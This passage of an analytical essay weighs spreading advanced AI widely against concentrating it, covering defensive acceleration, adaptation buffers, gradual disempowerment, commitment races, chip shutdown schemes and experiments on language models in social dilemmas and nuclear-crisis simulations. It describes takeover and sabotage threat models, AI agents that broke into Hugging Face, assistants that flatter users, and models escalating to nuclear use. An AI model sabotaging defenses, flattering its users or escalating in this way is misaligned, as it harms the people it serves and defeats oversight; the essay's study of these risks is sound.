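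Buterin gives three preconditions for shared defenses to work. The local forces responsible for physical security must not all obey the leading AI. The leading AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once. And it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. All three depend on other AIs staying close to the leader in capability, and Buterin acknowledged on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a sudden leap by one AI could end that. He concludes that opposing open-source AI becomes riskier if these arguments are right, though he would not speed up the most advanced AI simply because it was open.

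Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack. But he thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large to defend against, because the stronger AI could think of something the defenders had missed or sabotage their work. In the comments, abramdemski pointed out that all the defensive technology in the scenario would come from the same AIs that were planning the attack. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, was more hopeful. He argued that any takeover would have to wait years for physical infrastructure, so a defender six months behind might still be able to stop it. He added that people could compare an AI's proposals for defense with those of human experts and be suspicious if it left out a good one.

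Sabotage remains a worry even if the systems are aligned. A company whose obedient AI designed the air filters and security software for half the world could order the AI to leave a weakness in them. Buyers would need designs that a rival's AI could inspect, which is a good argument for Buterin's insistence on open source.

Buterin also defends a lower standard than safety. He concedes that a biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous under any of his plans. He argues only that an AI already in a powerful position would hesitate to attack if the attack were likely to fail at least partly. The same risk of failure may deter a government, but it wouldn't deter the people Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, who have no position to protect.

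### Adaptation buffers

In the hazard formula, defenses matter only if they are ready when the dangerous capability reaches the public. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that controls on which systems people build become harder to maintain as the number of developers grows, and that they block good uses as well as bad ones. Alongside such controls, they recommended working on adaptation, meaning reducing the harm that a given capability does at a given level of spread.

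Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board until 2023, gives this work a deadline in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She observes that the best AI model of the day costs more and more to train, but matching any fixed level of ability rapidly becomes cheaper. A government can regulate the most advanced systems by concentrating on a few enormous data centres, but to keep the public from ever having a model that can teach a novice to make smallpox, it has to control smaller computers every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

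She therefore proposes treating the delay as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For computer security, she suggests helping power and water companies change their practices, building the newest models into widely used security products, and planning how to recover from large attacks. For biology, she suggests screening orders for dangerous materials, developing drugs that work against many viruses, and stockpiling protective equipment. She adds that she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

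The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee the capability, not when a model first has it, so better forecasts lengthen it. Delaying the release of powerful weights also lengthens it. Toner supports such delays but opposes plans to keep a capability from the public forever.

New dangers could arrive faster than people can deal with them. Suppose preparing for one takes 18 months, which would be quick for anything that involves installing equipment in buildings. If one new danger appears each year, governments have one or two to deal with at any time. If AI research speeds up and one appears each month, they have 18. Even if the buffer for each danger were long enough, the preparations could still fail for lack of engineers, money and attention. Toner says she wouldn't like humanity's chances if several new threats arrived together within a few years.

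Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a different objection in the comments on Kokotajlo's post. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-caused delusions before the delusions appeared. People often fail to use the time they have to prepare, even when the danger is familiar. Covid-19 supports his objection to some extent, since the world had studied pandemics for decades and still ran short of masks.

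### Giving defenders the first turn

Two AI companies have deliberately given defenders a head start against hackers. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find flaws in their own code before attackers did. Anthropic said that the model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their care. But Anthropic said that developers had by then repaired less than 1% of the flaws.

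The partners' exclusive advantage was short, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later and it did as well on AISI's simulated network as the first version of Mythos Preview. For ordinary customers, the buffer then depended on GPT-5.5 refusing to help with attacks. The lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured for open models is a rough guide to how long defenders can expect to have before anyone can run an equally skilled model without safeguards.

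In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model whose hacking ability it had rated "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen access gradually. If Peter Haigh of the NCSC is right that equally capable open-weight models will exist during 2027, defenders will have had four to sixteen months after Astra's release to prepare.

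It is hard to tell whether the early access prevented attacks. Many owners take weeks to install fixes, and the British attack figures can't show what would have happened if everyone had received the models at once.

The partners were mostly large organisations, many of them American. A hospital with old equipment would have benefited only if a supplier passed on the repairs. Anthropic chose which companies received Mythos Preview, which was also a powerful tool for attack. Giving defenders access first works because one company can withhold the model from everyone else, so it requires a temporary concentration of the power that diffusion would spread. Defenders could not get this head start if several developers published weights as soon as they finished training.

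### Where defense falls short

Felix's objection that a single gap is enough applies to d/acc too, since excellent software doesn't stop a pathogen. Buterin answered on the 80,000 Hours podcast that an attacker's advantage in one domain isn't by itself a failure. This is reasonable when the attacker is a state that wants to win a war, because cheap missiles are less tempting if the victim can hide, recover and strike back. It is less reasonable when the attacker only wants to kill people, because they don't need to win in any other domain.

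Some defenses also cost far more than the attacks they stop. Bostrom estimates that his surveillance system would cost $140 per person a year. If clean air cost the same, protecting eight billion people would take about $1.1 trillion a year, over a million times the cost of a $1 million attack. Defenders would fail Jervis's test of whether a dollar spent on defense can offset a dollar spent on offense, but they could afford the system, since it would take less than 1% of world output. They couldn't afford twenty such defenses, each against a different weapon, because these would take almost a fifth of world output, and the attacker would still need only one weapon. Machine labour might make the equipment much cheaper, but it would make the weapons cheaper too.

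Nobody can stockpile cures for weapons that haven't been imagined, so the best preparation is equipment that works against unknown threats. A filter removes particles whatever they contain. Buterin also wants machines that read all the genetic material in an air sample, whereas the common PCR test finds only sequences chosen beforehand. But even general equipment is designed around assumptions about what an attack will look like. Sequencing machines depend on enzymes that handle ordinary DNA, so they would probably miss the mirror bacteria that worried biologists in 2024. Buterin acknowledges that his biological defenses don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones. He thinks attacks using these would be slower than the attack in *AI 2027* and easier to retaliate against in kind.

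Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reject defensive acceleration as a main strategy. They work at MIRI, which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They discuss defensive acceleration as one way a world with many private developers and little regulation might end well. Defenders would have to develop defensive technology quickly, and it would have to prevent harm even while weapons improved rapidly. Barnett and Scher consider both assumptions dubious and think it "reckless to rely on them". Biological weapons are their main example of something much easier to use than to stop. They say strict controls on the supply of dangerous materials could make the plan more viable but would probably need far more government involvement.

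Barnett and Scher also doubt that several competing developers would spread power as evenly as supporters hope. The companies could still make a small number of people extremely rich, and good defenses against invasion don't stop someone from seizing power through extortion. Barnett and Scher call the net effect on power unclear. Their paper identifies d/acc's weak points but doesn't estimate how likely each is to fail, so it gives reason to doubt that defense is enough but doesn't show that it isn't.

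### Does diffusion defeat itself?

If defense isn't enough, supporters of diffusion face an argument that many of their critics make in some form. It has four premises.

1. Superintelligence will enable small groups to make at least one catastrophic weapon that nobody can defend against.
2. People can survive such a weapon only by preventing anyone from making it.
3. Preventing that requires somebody who can watch everyone and overpower anyone, including other governments.
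4. Whoever can do this has a monopoly on power.

If all four are true, a world with many holders ends either in catastrophe or in the monopoly it was meant to avoid.

**The weapon.** Nobody can prove or disprove the first premise today, for the same reasons that nobody can settle Nielsen's intuition about undiscovered technology. But the argument doesn't need a perfect weapon, since losing a few cities would probably make voters accept a powerful enforcer. However, a weapon that has no defense when someone invents it may have one five years later, in which case people would only need to prevent its use for those five years.

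Kokotajlo supports the second premise with the example of murder, which societies deal with by hunting down murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He would armour the sheep where possible, in Buterin's phrase, but thinks people sometimes have no choice but to hunt the wolves. Buterin himself wrote in 2023 that he didn't want a world where everyone has to wear literal body armour.

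Many countries have very little murder even though they don't watch everyone. Police mostly arrive after the killing and rely on the fear of punishment, and the world still has more than 400,000 murders a year. Society can survive that, but if a single successful attack could kill millions, enforcers would have to stop people beforehand, including people who don't fear prison.

An enforcer could watch a few things that attackers need instead of watching everyone. DNA suppliers already screen orders, and only a handful of manufacturers make advanced AI chips. Inspectors who watched these suppliers would have little reason to look inside anyone's home.

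Chip controls would work for a limited time. Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today, and that better methods and hardware halve this number every four months. After about four and a half years it takes eight chips, which would fit in a basement. If the number halves every eight months, this takes nine years. Buterin himself expects that whatever needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later. A superintelligence would presumably find better methods sooner. Chip controls can therefore lengthen the adaptation buffer, but keeping them effective would eventually require inspecting places as small as basements.

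Controls on materials may last longer, but they can weaken too. In 2017 Canadian scientists announced that they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail, for about $100,000. Governments had guarded the remaining smallpox samples for decades on the assumption that samples were the hard thing to get. The third premise is false wherever a real bottleneck exists, but only while the bottleneck lasts.

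Universal monitoring need not put one party in charge, because cryptography can divide control of the data among several parties. Mathematicians have known since 1979 how to split a secret key into parts so that, for example, any three of five holders can rebuild it but any two learn nothing about it. Governments could encrypt records of DNA orders or chip use with such a key and give the parts to five rivals, so that nobody could search the records unless three of them agreed. A screening system called SecureDNA already uses a related technique, with parts of the key held on several servers, to check DNA orders against a list of dangerous sequences without revealing the orders.

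The number of parts needed for a search determines whether the greater risk is an abusive search going ahead or a justified one being blocked. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of joining an abusive search and, separately, a 10% chance of refusing a justified one.

| Who must agree to a search | Chance that enough holders join an abusive search | Chance that refusals block a justified search |
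|---|---|---|
| A single authority | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five holders to agree before anyone can read the records makes both kinds of failure about eleven times less likely than trusting one authority, if the holders decide independently. The protection is much weaker if three of them are allies, or if all five use the same company's AI for advice. The scheme also divides only the right to read the records, so whoever runs the sensors could still add a secret one.

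Buterin has proposed dividing the power to stop AI development in a similar way. *d/acc* describes a small trusted component in each industrial AI chip that would let it keep running only if it received three signatures a week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Withholding the signatures would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99%. He imagines doing this for a year or two if near-superintelligent AI began to act in ways that risked catastrophe. He prefers liability rules and would turn to the chip scheme only if he became convinced they were too weak.

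The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could keep a favoured country's machines running while shutting down the rest. This answers the fourth premise well, because the power to stop all the machines would not let the signatories use them to rule anyone. But since all three must sign, any one of them could shut down the world's data centres by withholding its signature, and might demand something in return for signing. Chips made before the scheme, or made secretly without the component, would become very valuable during a shutdown. Buterin would use random inspections to find them. He also accepts that the scheme is a stopgap, since it deliberately excludes consumer hardware and would not stop a dangerous model that already ran on a laptop.

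Even if control of the records and the off switch is divided, someone still has to use force to stop anyone who is building the weapon. Kokotajlo wants an international body to govern advanced AI, and says it would be one hegemon only in the sense that the UN Security Council is. He thinks this is reasonably likely to work even if attack generally beats defense. A commenter, Noah Weinberger, replied that each of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions and uses the veto to protect itself and its allies, so a binding treaty would be unlikely without reform.

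History offers some support for Kokotajlo. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies in 1968, yet both backed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons because neither wanted more nuclear states. Fifty-eight years later, nine states have nuclear weapons. Since smallpox was eradicated, the official stocks of the virus have been kept in two laboratories, one American and one Russian, and the World Health Organization inspects both. These arrangements restrained most of the world without putting any one country in control. They also left the enforcers with weapons that others had agreed not to have, and four countries that never joined the nuclear treaty or later left it built their own.

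Enforcers who trust one another too much can agree to rule everyone else, which is also a monopoly, but without enough trust each may protect an ally who is building a banned weapon. Cold War rivals found a workable level of trust for controlling uranium, which is scarce and hard to enrich. Enforcers would have to find that level again, and more quickly, for every weapon that a superintelligence made easy to build.

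In response to calls for a hegemon, Buterin argues that defenses should "armor the sheep" and rely less on hunting wolves. In *My response to AI 2027* he writes that discussions of Bostrom's vulnerable world often assume that universal surveillance by a single power is the only solution. He thinks this can't work where no such power exists, and a state that tried to build one would alarm its rivals, as in Jervis's security dilemma. A powerful AI could also take over a central defense system and turn it against the people it protected. If the hegemon became misaligned, nobody would have countermeasures. He calls his arguments speculative and says people shouldn't treat them as near-certainties.

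These are strong reasons to fear a central enforcer, and most people who make the four-premise argument would agree, but they don't make shared defenses any more effective. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as high in a lightly regulated world and low under a single American project. They rate the risk of a lasting bad regime as medium in the former and high in the latter. Anyone who accepts these ratings faces a trade-off, and can't settle it by pointing to the dangers of only one option.

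## Could every system be aligned and most people still lose power?

A world with many holders could also go wrong without an attacker or a would-be ruler. Every system could follow its holder's orders while most people gradually lost their influence over the economy and the government. Competition could push holders into choices they all regret, and companies and governments might stop looking after people whose work they no longer needed.

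### Companies that run without people

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described the danger from competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A "multipolar" world has several great powers instead of one. He told several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is to blame.

One scenario, "The Production Web", begins with software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction and utilities, start trading mainly with one another, and robotic factories let them build almost anything. Within a few years most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous payments.

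Goods become very cheap, so few people complain. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without records to audit. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them, and courts see no harm because customers pay so little. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

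Critch varied the details of his scenario and reached the same ending each time. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and countries that regulate strictly either loosen their rules or fall behind. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone can take the lead and a member who wanders off soon rejoins the others. Correcting one company may achieve little, because a competitor takes its place. He wanted people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as align the systems.

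Commenters objected that the systems in the story are simply misaligned. They argued that an aligned system running a company would leave the profits for shareholders to spend as they liked, and would warn the board of a coming disaster. Critch replied that the boards themselves would give the fatal instructions. Consulting the board takes time, so each board would tell its system to decide without it, while wishing the other boards would stop doing the same. One commenter answered that a system that keeps its owner content day to day while moving away from what she really wants is a standard example of misalignment. By the definition used here, the commenter is right about the later stages of the story, but the first steps require only obedient systems and owners afraid of falling behind.

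The answer depends largely on how much serving people slows a company's growth. Suppose a company's rivals reinvest 99% of what their capital earns, while it reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. By the time the rivals have grown 10,000-fold, the company has grown about 6,900-fold and lost less than a third of its relative size. If consulting people instead halves its growth rate, it grows only 100-fold over the same period and shrinks to 1% of its former relative size. Critch's critics expect a slowdown like the first, while he fears one closer to the second, at least early on.

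The critics also doubted that governments would let this scenario play out. They argued that the governments strong enough to control the companies are few enough to negotiate with one another, and that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that they were about to die. But one of these critics conceded that this could change if AI let small firms and countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them. Advocates of broad diffusion want something close to that, so the critics' argument weakens as more actors gain capable AI.

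### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without any sudden takeover. People influence large institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need their work, which gives companies a reason to pay them and governments a reason to keep them healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of influence to weaken as AI replaces human labour and thought.

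In the economy, people who earn no wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. In politics, a government that can tax machines and deploy robots has less reason to listen to its citizens. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, traces liberal democracy to states' need for capable citizens, as Felix did, and called it a historical "aberration" in an interview with Rob Wiblin.

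Oil states are a partial test, since their governments can fund themselves with revenue that takes few workers to produce. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. A country's existing habits and laws may therefore protect its citizens for a long time, though Norway still needs its people for almost everything except producing oil.

Until now, an ideology that ruined or killed its followers tended to disappear with them. If machines wrote most of what people read and kept the economy running, such an ideology could keep spreading despite the harm. Losses of economic, political and cultural influence could also reinforce one another, since money influences politics and culture, and both affect who gets the money.

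Evidence from today's systems shows that an AI can please a user without serving her interests. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's view of reality, replace her values or lead her to act against them. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users tended to rate the risky conversations more highly. The paper does not treat following an AI's advice as harmful in itself. It connects its findings to gradual disempowerment through competition, in which teams of people and AI may displace everyone else by working faster, even if their work reflects human values less well.

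### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that AI will be able to replace people almost everywhere, including in government and the army. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disaster for assuming that technological progress will not stall. If it stalled while companies still needed many workers, those workers would keep some of their bargaining power.

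The gradual disempowerment framework also assumes that institutions serve people reasonably well today. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the framework depends on this, because people can correct a drifting institution only if it still responds to them. If institutions already serve people badly, proposals that rely on institutions to respond may fail from the start.

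The most criticized assumption is that people can't keep control through property, law and votes after their labour loses its value. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson points out that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do, owners can make more copies until wages fall to roughly the systems' running costs, and governments could tax whatever remained at more than 50%.

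Davidson also asks how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose power. They are few, they would have truthful advisers if alignment succeeded, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. He guesses that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He expects change to be gradual, so he thinks people could respond as problems appeared. Climate change is a discouraging precedent, because governments have done too little despite decades of detailed warnings.

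His reply offers reassurance about humanity as a whole, but little about most people. Only a small fraction of people own significant capital, and he accepts that the process could concentrate wealth and political power in that group without anyone plotting a takeover. The most plausible version of gradual disempowerment would therefore leave a few people in charge and everyone else dependent on them.

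Davidson found the threat to everyone more convincing when he imagined a world with about twenty leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries and hundreds of firms selling adapted models. Its AI systems don't seek power, but they aren't fully aligned either. Firms compete to sell flattering assistants, and many customers prefer one that plays down the dangers. People who insist on honest advice become a shrinking minority. This world is fairly diffuse, and its large number of competitors is partly why it goes wrong.

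### The same system with more compute

Wealth matters even if everyone can use the same model, because a rich holder can run more copies of it for longer. Suppose one large AI company, 1,000 smaller firms and a million other people divide a country's computing power (compute) as in the middle columns of this table. The last two columns show the result if the government transferred half of the company's share to the public.

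| Holders | Share of compute | Share per holder | Share after transfer | Share per holder after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 large company | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 1,000 smaller firms | 30% | 0.03% | 30% | 0.03% |
| 1 million people | 10% | 0.00001% | 40% | 0.00004% |

For some tasks, it hardly matters how many copies of a system a person can run. Once her system has filled in her tax form correctly or diagnosed her illness, a million more copies would add nothing. Cheap access would do a lot to make people more equal in these tasks.

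In a race for a patent, a profitable trade or a flaw in a rival's software, only the first to finish wins. If the chance of finishing first is proportional to compute, then before the transfer the company wins 60 races in 100 and the million people win ten between them. One person racing the company alone would win about once in 6 million attempts. The transfer raises that chance only to about one in 750,000. But if the million people pooled their 40% of the compute, they would beat the company more often than not.

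People with less compute could also lose out in negotiations. An insurer could rehearse a conversation with a customer thousands of times, while her own agent had enough compute for one attempt. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a small example of unequal agents, though they differed in model quality rather than compute. Claude agents haggled over personal belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. In the main run, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In other runs, Anthropic secretly gave some people a stronger model, Opus 4.5, and others the weaker Haiku 4.5. The stronger agents got better prices, usually by a few dollars an item. But people with weaker agents thought their deals were about as fair as everyone else did, and people who don't notice they are losing have no reason to ask for a better agent.

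### Racing to make a threat

Two capable agents can also harm each other while each serves its own holder faithfully. Suppose they dispute something worth 10 points. If neither makes a threat, they get 5 each. If only one commits to fighting unless it gets everything, the other does better to give way and get nothing than to fight. If both commit, they fight, and each loses 50.

The agent that commits first wins, so each has a reason to commit before finding out what the other has done. An agent that waits may learn that its rival has already committed, and would then have to yield. Daniel Kokotajlo called this a commitment race in 2019. The race penalises careful thought, because an agent that stops to consider everyone's interests is likely to commit too late.

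In this example, neither side gains by threatening more or less often when each threatens in one dispute out of 11. Both then threaten in one dispute out of 121, so over 100 disputes the chance of at least one ruinous fight is about 56%, even though nobody has made a mistake or disobeyed an order.

Critch's "Flash War" is a story of this kind. Two countries build systems that watch each other's weapons and automatically retaliate with full force. One system malfunctions and causes a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but they have public orders to retaliate and the faulty system misinforms them, with the same result. A commenter suggested that even mostly aligned systems might sincerely persuade their governments to make such threats. A sceptic replied that a system good enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons should be able to predict the danger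 and report it. That seems right for a slow arms race, but it is less reassuring in a crisis where each side thinks the other is about to commit.

### Experiments with interacting agents

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 on how AI models behave when their interests conflict had mixed results. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado gave each model 100 points to keep or put into a common pool, which they doubled and divided equally among the players. In a group of four, each contribution returns 50 points to the contributor and gives 150 to the other three combined, so the group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping its points. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while its o1 model, which reasons at length before answering, contributed 20%.

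This matters for diffusion because people usually expect more intelligent systems to cooperate better. The o1 model may just have recognised a standard economics puzzle and given the textbook answer, but that answer is selfish in a single game with strangers.

When players deal with each other repeatedly, they can punish selfishness. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with about 32,000 decisions in all. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against one another and against simple strategies such as tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those who betrayed them. OpenAI's kept cooperating, and did very badly when the other players were hostile. Anthropic's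 were the most willing to forgive. If holders chose agents by their results, they would stop using the generous ones in a hostile environment.

Payne later tested threats directly in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it knew there was a deadline. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to compliance.

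The simulation counts against the assumption that skilled negotiators will naturally find a peaceful settlement. But the simulated leaders had no real cities to lose, and the models may have imitated the crises in thrillers and strategy books. The simulation does not show that governments would let AI launch weapons, or that the models would launch real ones.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face cooperated far more readily, but nearly all were copies of one model. Agents of competing holders would have more reason to distrust one another.

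### Advocates that bargain for ordinary people

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, hopes the same abilities will give ordinary people more power. His essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap. In practice, finding everyone affected, agreeing on a price and enforcing the deal are expensive, so governments impose general rules instead.

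Krier imagines that everyone has a loyal AI advocate that does this work almost for free. If a child on a street has asthma, the family's advocate could charge diesel trucks more to drive past. A truck's agent would then pay or take another route, and the advocate could waive the charge for a neighbour on her way to hospital. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the advocates of 10,000 residents could form a coalition at once and demand a single price. Such coalitions would solve the problem in the compute example, where the million people had enough compute to compete with the company, but only if they acted together.

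Some residents might hold out for an absurd price. Krier suggests that each person privately state the least she would accept, after which software makes one offer on behalf of everyone and pays each the same amount. He argues that nobody would gain by exaggerating, but this is true only if a resident's own figure can't raise the payment. If the payment has to satisfy the most demanding resident, she can raise it by exaggerating until the buyer gives up. Krier would also tax people on the prices they claim, so exaggerating would cost them money.

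Easy bargaining doesn't guarantee a stable agreement. Suppose any two of three parties can gain 10 by making a deal, and all three together can gain 12. To stop any pair from leaving, each pair must receive at least 10, which requires a total of 15. Only 12 is available, so under any agreement, two of the parties could do better by making a different deal. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) recounts how economists used an example like this to challenge Coase, who said it had not changed his views. *Coasean Keep-away*, by Barry, Hatfield and Kominers, shows that transaction costs can be high even between a few parties who can easily talk. It calls these voluntary transaction costs, and faster agents would not necessarily remove them.

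Inequality is a more serious problem. A reader of the essay on the Cosmos Institute website objected that contracts for everything would favour the rich, who would have the best agents. Krier acknowledges that even with identical agents, a poor farmer might sell a rich factory the right to pollute because he needs the money now. The law also has to decide who starts with which right, and it matters a great deal whether the factory pays to pollute or the farmer pays for clean air. Krier leaves this to courts and democratic politics, which he hopes agents will improve.

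The plan therefore relies on a state that enforces contracts and defends people's rights. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that states will keep doing this once they don't need their citizens. Krier admits that a ruler can always break a promise, because no higher authority can enforce it. He proposes automated audits and public records that would make abuses harder to hide. These help if citizens can still punish the government, but an advocate can't give them that power by negotiating well. Krier also says his system can't stop someone who wants to release a pathogen, and he leaves that to the state too.

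### Agreements that agents can check

Better verification could make some races unnecessary. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how two programs can cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the game Herd feared. Each program reads the other's code, cooperates if it is identical to its own, and otherwise betrays. A player who wants to betray has to submit different code, which the other program detects and answers with a betrayal, so neither player gains by cheating.

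Holders could use a more flexible version to make promises that depend on each other's promises. The boards in Critch's story could each agree to restore human checks if the others did too. They would need proof that the program on display was the one running the company, and that no second system was acting in secret. Proving something about one program is much easier than ruling out a secret one, which could mean searching every computer a rival owns.

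The same tools would make threats more believable. An agent that can prove it will keep a promise can also prove that it will fight unless it gets its way. Its opponents could remove the reward for threatening them by proving that they never yield to threats, but only if they do so before the threat is made. It would be safer if everyone agreed on such a rule before anyone knows who would gain from breaking it.

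### Public shares of compute and capital

The government could also give people something to bargain with. Krier proposes vouchers for basic AI services, similar to Sweden's school vouchers, and perhaps a basic allowance of compute to spend as they chose. He would add support for legal representation and democratic participation, where equality matters most. Vouchers would help with tasks that need only a modest amount of compute, but people could not win races against large companies unless the compute allowance was large and they pooled it.

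A share of capital would do more, because it would rise in value with the companies that won the races. Under Davidson's assumptions, taxes could support everyone generously. Countries that competed for AI companies by cutting taxes would make this harder, as in the version of Critch's story where strict regulators fall behind. People might also sell their shares. Someone who sold her compute and capital for cash would live comfortably for a while but have no more say in the economy than before she received them.

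Alaska has run a small version since 1982. It invests part of its oil income in a public fund and pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget deficit, vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans could vote against him, and their state still needed their work. People whose work was no longer needed would depend much more heavily on their vote.

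## Should diffusion come now, later or never?

Few people in this debate claim to have found a safe option. Seth Herd, who defends giving superintelligence to a single ruler, calls that possibly the least bad choice. Daniel Kokotajlo's research group says the same of its own plan to delay superintelligence and spread the technology in the meantime. Governments could also let everyone have superintelligence as soon as it exists, leave it with a few states, or ban it for good.

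### One ruler

Herd expects whoever attacks first to have the advantage in a world of many holders. In August 2026 he added that one person with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would probably treat everyone well. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that most people wish others more good than harm, and that they behave worst when they are frightened or competing. Past rulers were usually both, because a king who lost his throne might lose his life and see his family tortured. A ruler with a perfectly loyal superintelligence would have nothing to fear, and Herd thinks such secure power "purifies" people, whereas competition for power corrupts them. The ruler could also make everyone else rich while giving up almost nothing, so even a weak preference for other people's welfare would be enough. Herd expects the ruler to grow wiser over decades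 or centuries of hearing criticism from other people and honest answers from his system.

Herd finds partial support in history, where he attributes most deaths under dictators to ignorance and bad management, not cruelty. In 1959, for example, a Soviet party chief promised Khrushchev that the Ryazan region would triple its meat production. Officials slaughtered so many animals to reach the target that they crippled production for years. Herd also thinks Russian nobles mistreated their serfs mainly because treating them better would have cost money. A superintelligence would remove both the ignorance and the need for money. But Herd's knowledge of serfdom comes from asking AI models, and he accepts that past rulers are only tangential evidence, since none of them had secure power. One reader objected that ordinary evil consists of hurting people for a small profit, and that a ruler with unlimited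 wealth would still have appetites to satisfy at other people's expense.

Herd estimates a 90–99% chance of a good or very good outcome if one person's power is already secure and the system obeys them. He thinks there is a 1–10% chance that this person will be horrible enough to produce a horrible future, and says his uncertainty is large. These figures exclude the risk that someone rushing to win loses control of the system, or that rivals start a war to stop them. Herd also admits that he would be undecided between control by one person and control by many if he weren't worried about badly misaligned systems. This is a large concession, because broad diffusion is a proposal for a world in which alignment works.

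Herd's essay grew out of a debate with another LessWrong user, cousin_it. They still disagreed after exchanging and revising statements in private for about a month. cousin_it argued that rulers treat people worse as the gap in power widens, whatever their character. King Leopold II was good to the Belgians while his agents brutalised the Congolese to make them collect rubber. Herd answered that a ruler with machines wouldn't need anyone to collect rubber. cousin_it replied that the United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans either. It took their land, but Herd thinks a ruler with whole galaxies to use would have no reason to do that. cousin_it pointed out that such a ruler would also have no particular reason to favour existing people, since he could create others he liked better.

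They also disagreed about whether a superintelligence advising a ruler would flatter him. Herd thinks it would do so only if he told it to, and that he would remember giving the order. cousin_it thinks rulers would insist on a flatterer from the start, and noted that the American government had already demanded that Anthropic's AI not restrict it in any way.

A commenter on the debate found a gap in Herd's optimism that a ruler will grow wiser with time. Herd assumes the ruler has some small chance each day of asking his system to help him become wiser, so he eventually will. But he might first ask for a change to his own mind that ends his interest in wisdom. If neither request can be undone, only the first one counts. A ruler who is nine times as likely to make the good request as the bad one on any given day has a 90% chance of making the good one first, and living longer doesn't improve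 those odds.

cousin_it's case for many holders is historical too. Famines killed millions of people in India under British rule, and stopped after independence. cousin_it expects defenses to improve along with weapons, so that if someone made a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI could find a cure in another. Felix rejected this assumption because it has to hold for every weapon.

Herd and cousin_it were closer than their essays suggest. Both would rather build no superintelligence, or a value-aligned one, than choose between giving obedient systems to one person and giving them to everybody. Herd supports spreading today's open models, and probably the next generation, so he and cousin_it disagree about how far diffusion should go.

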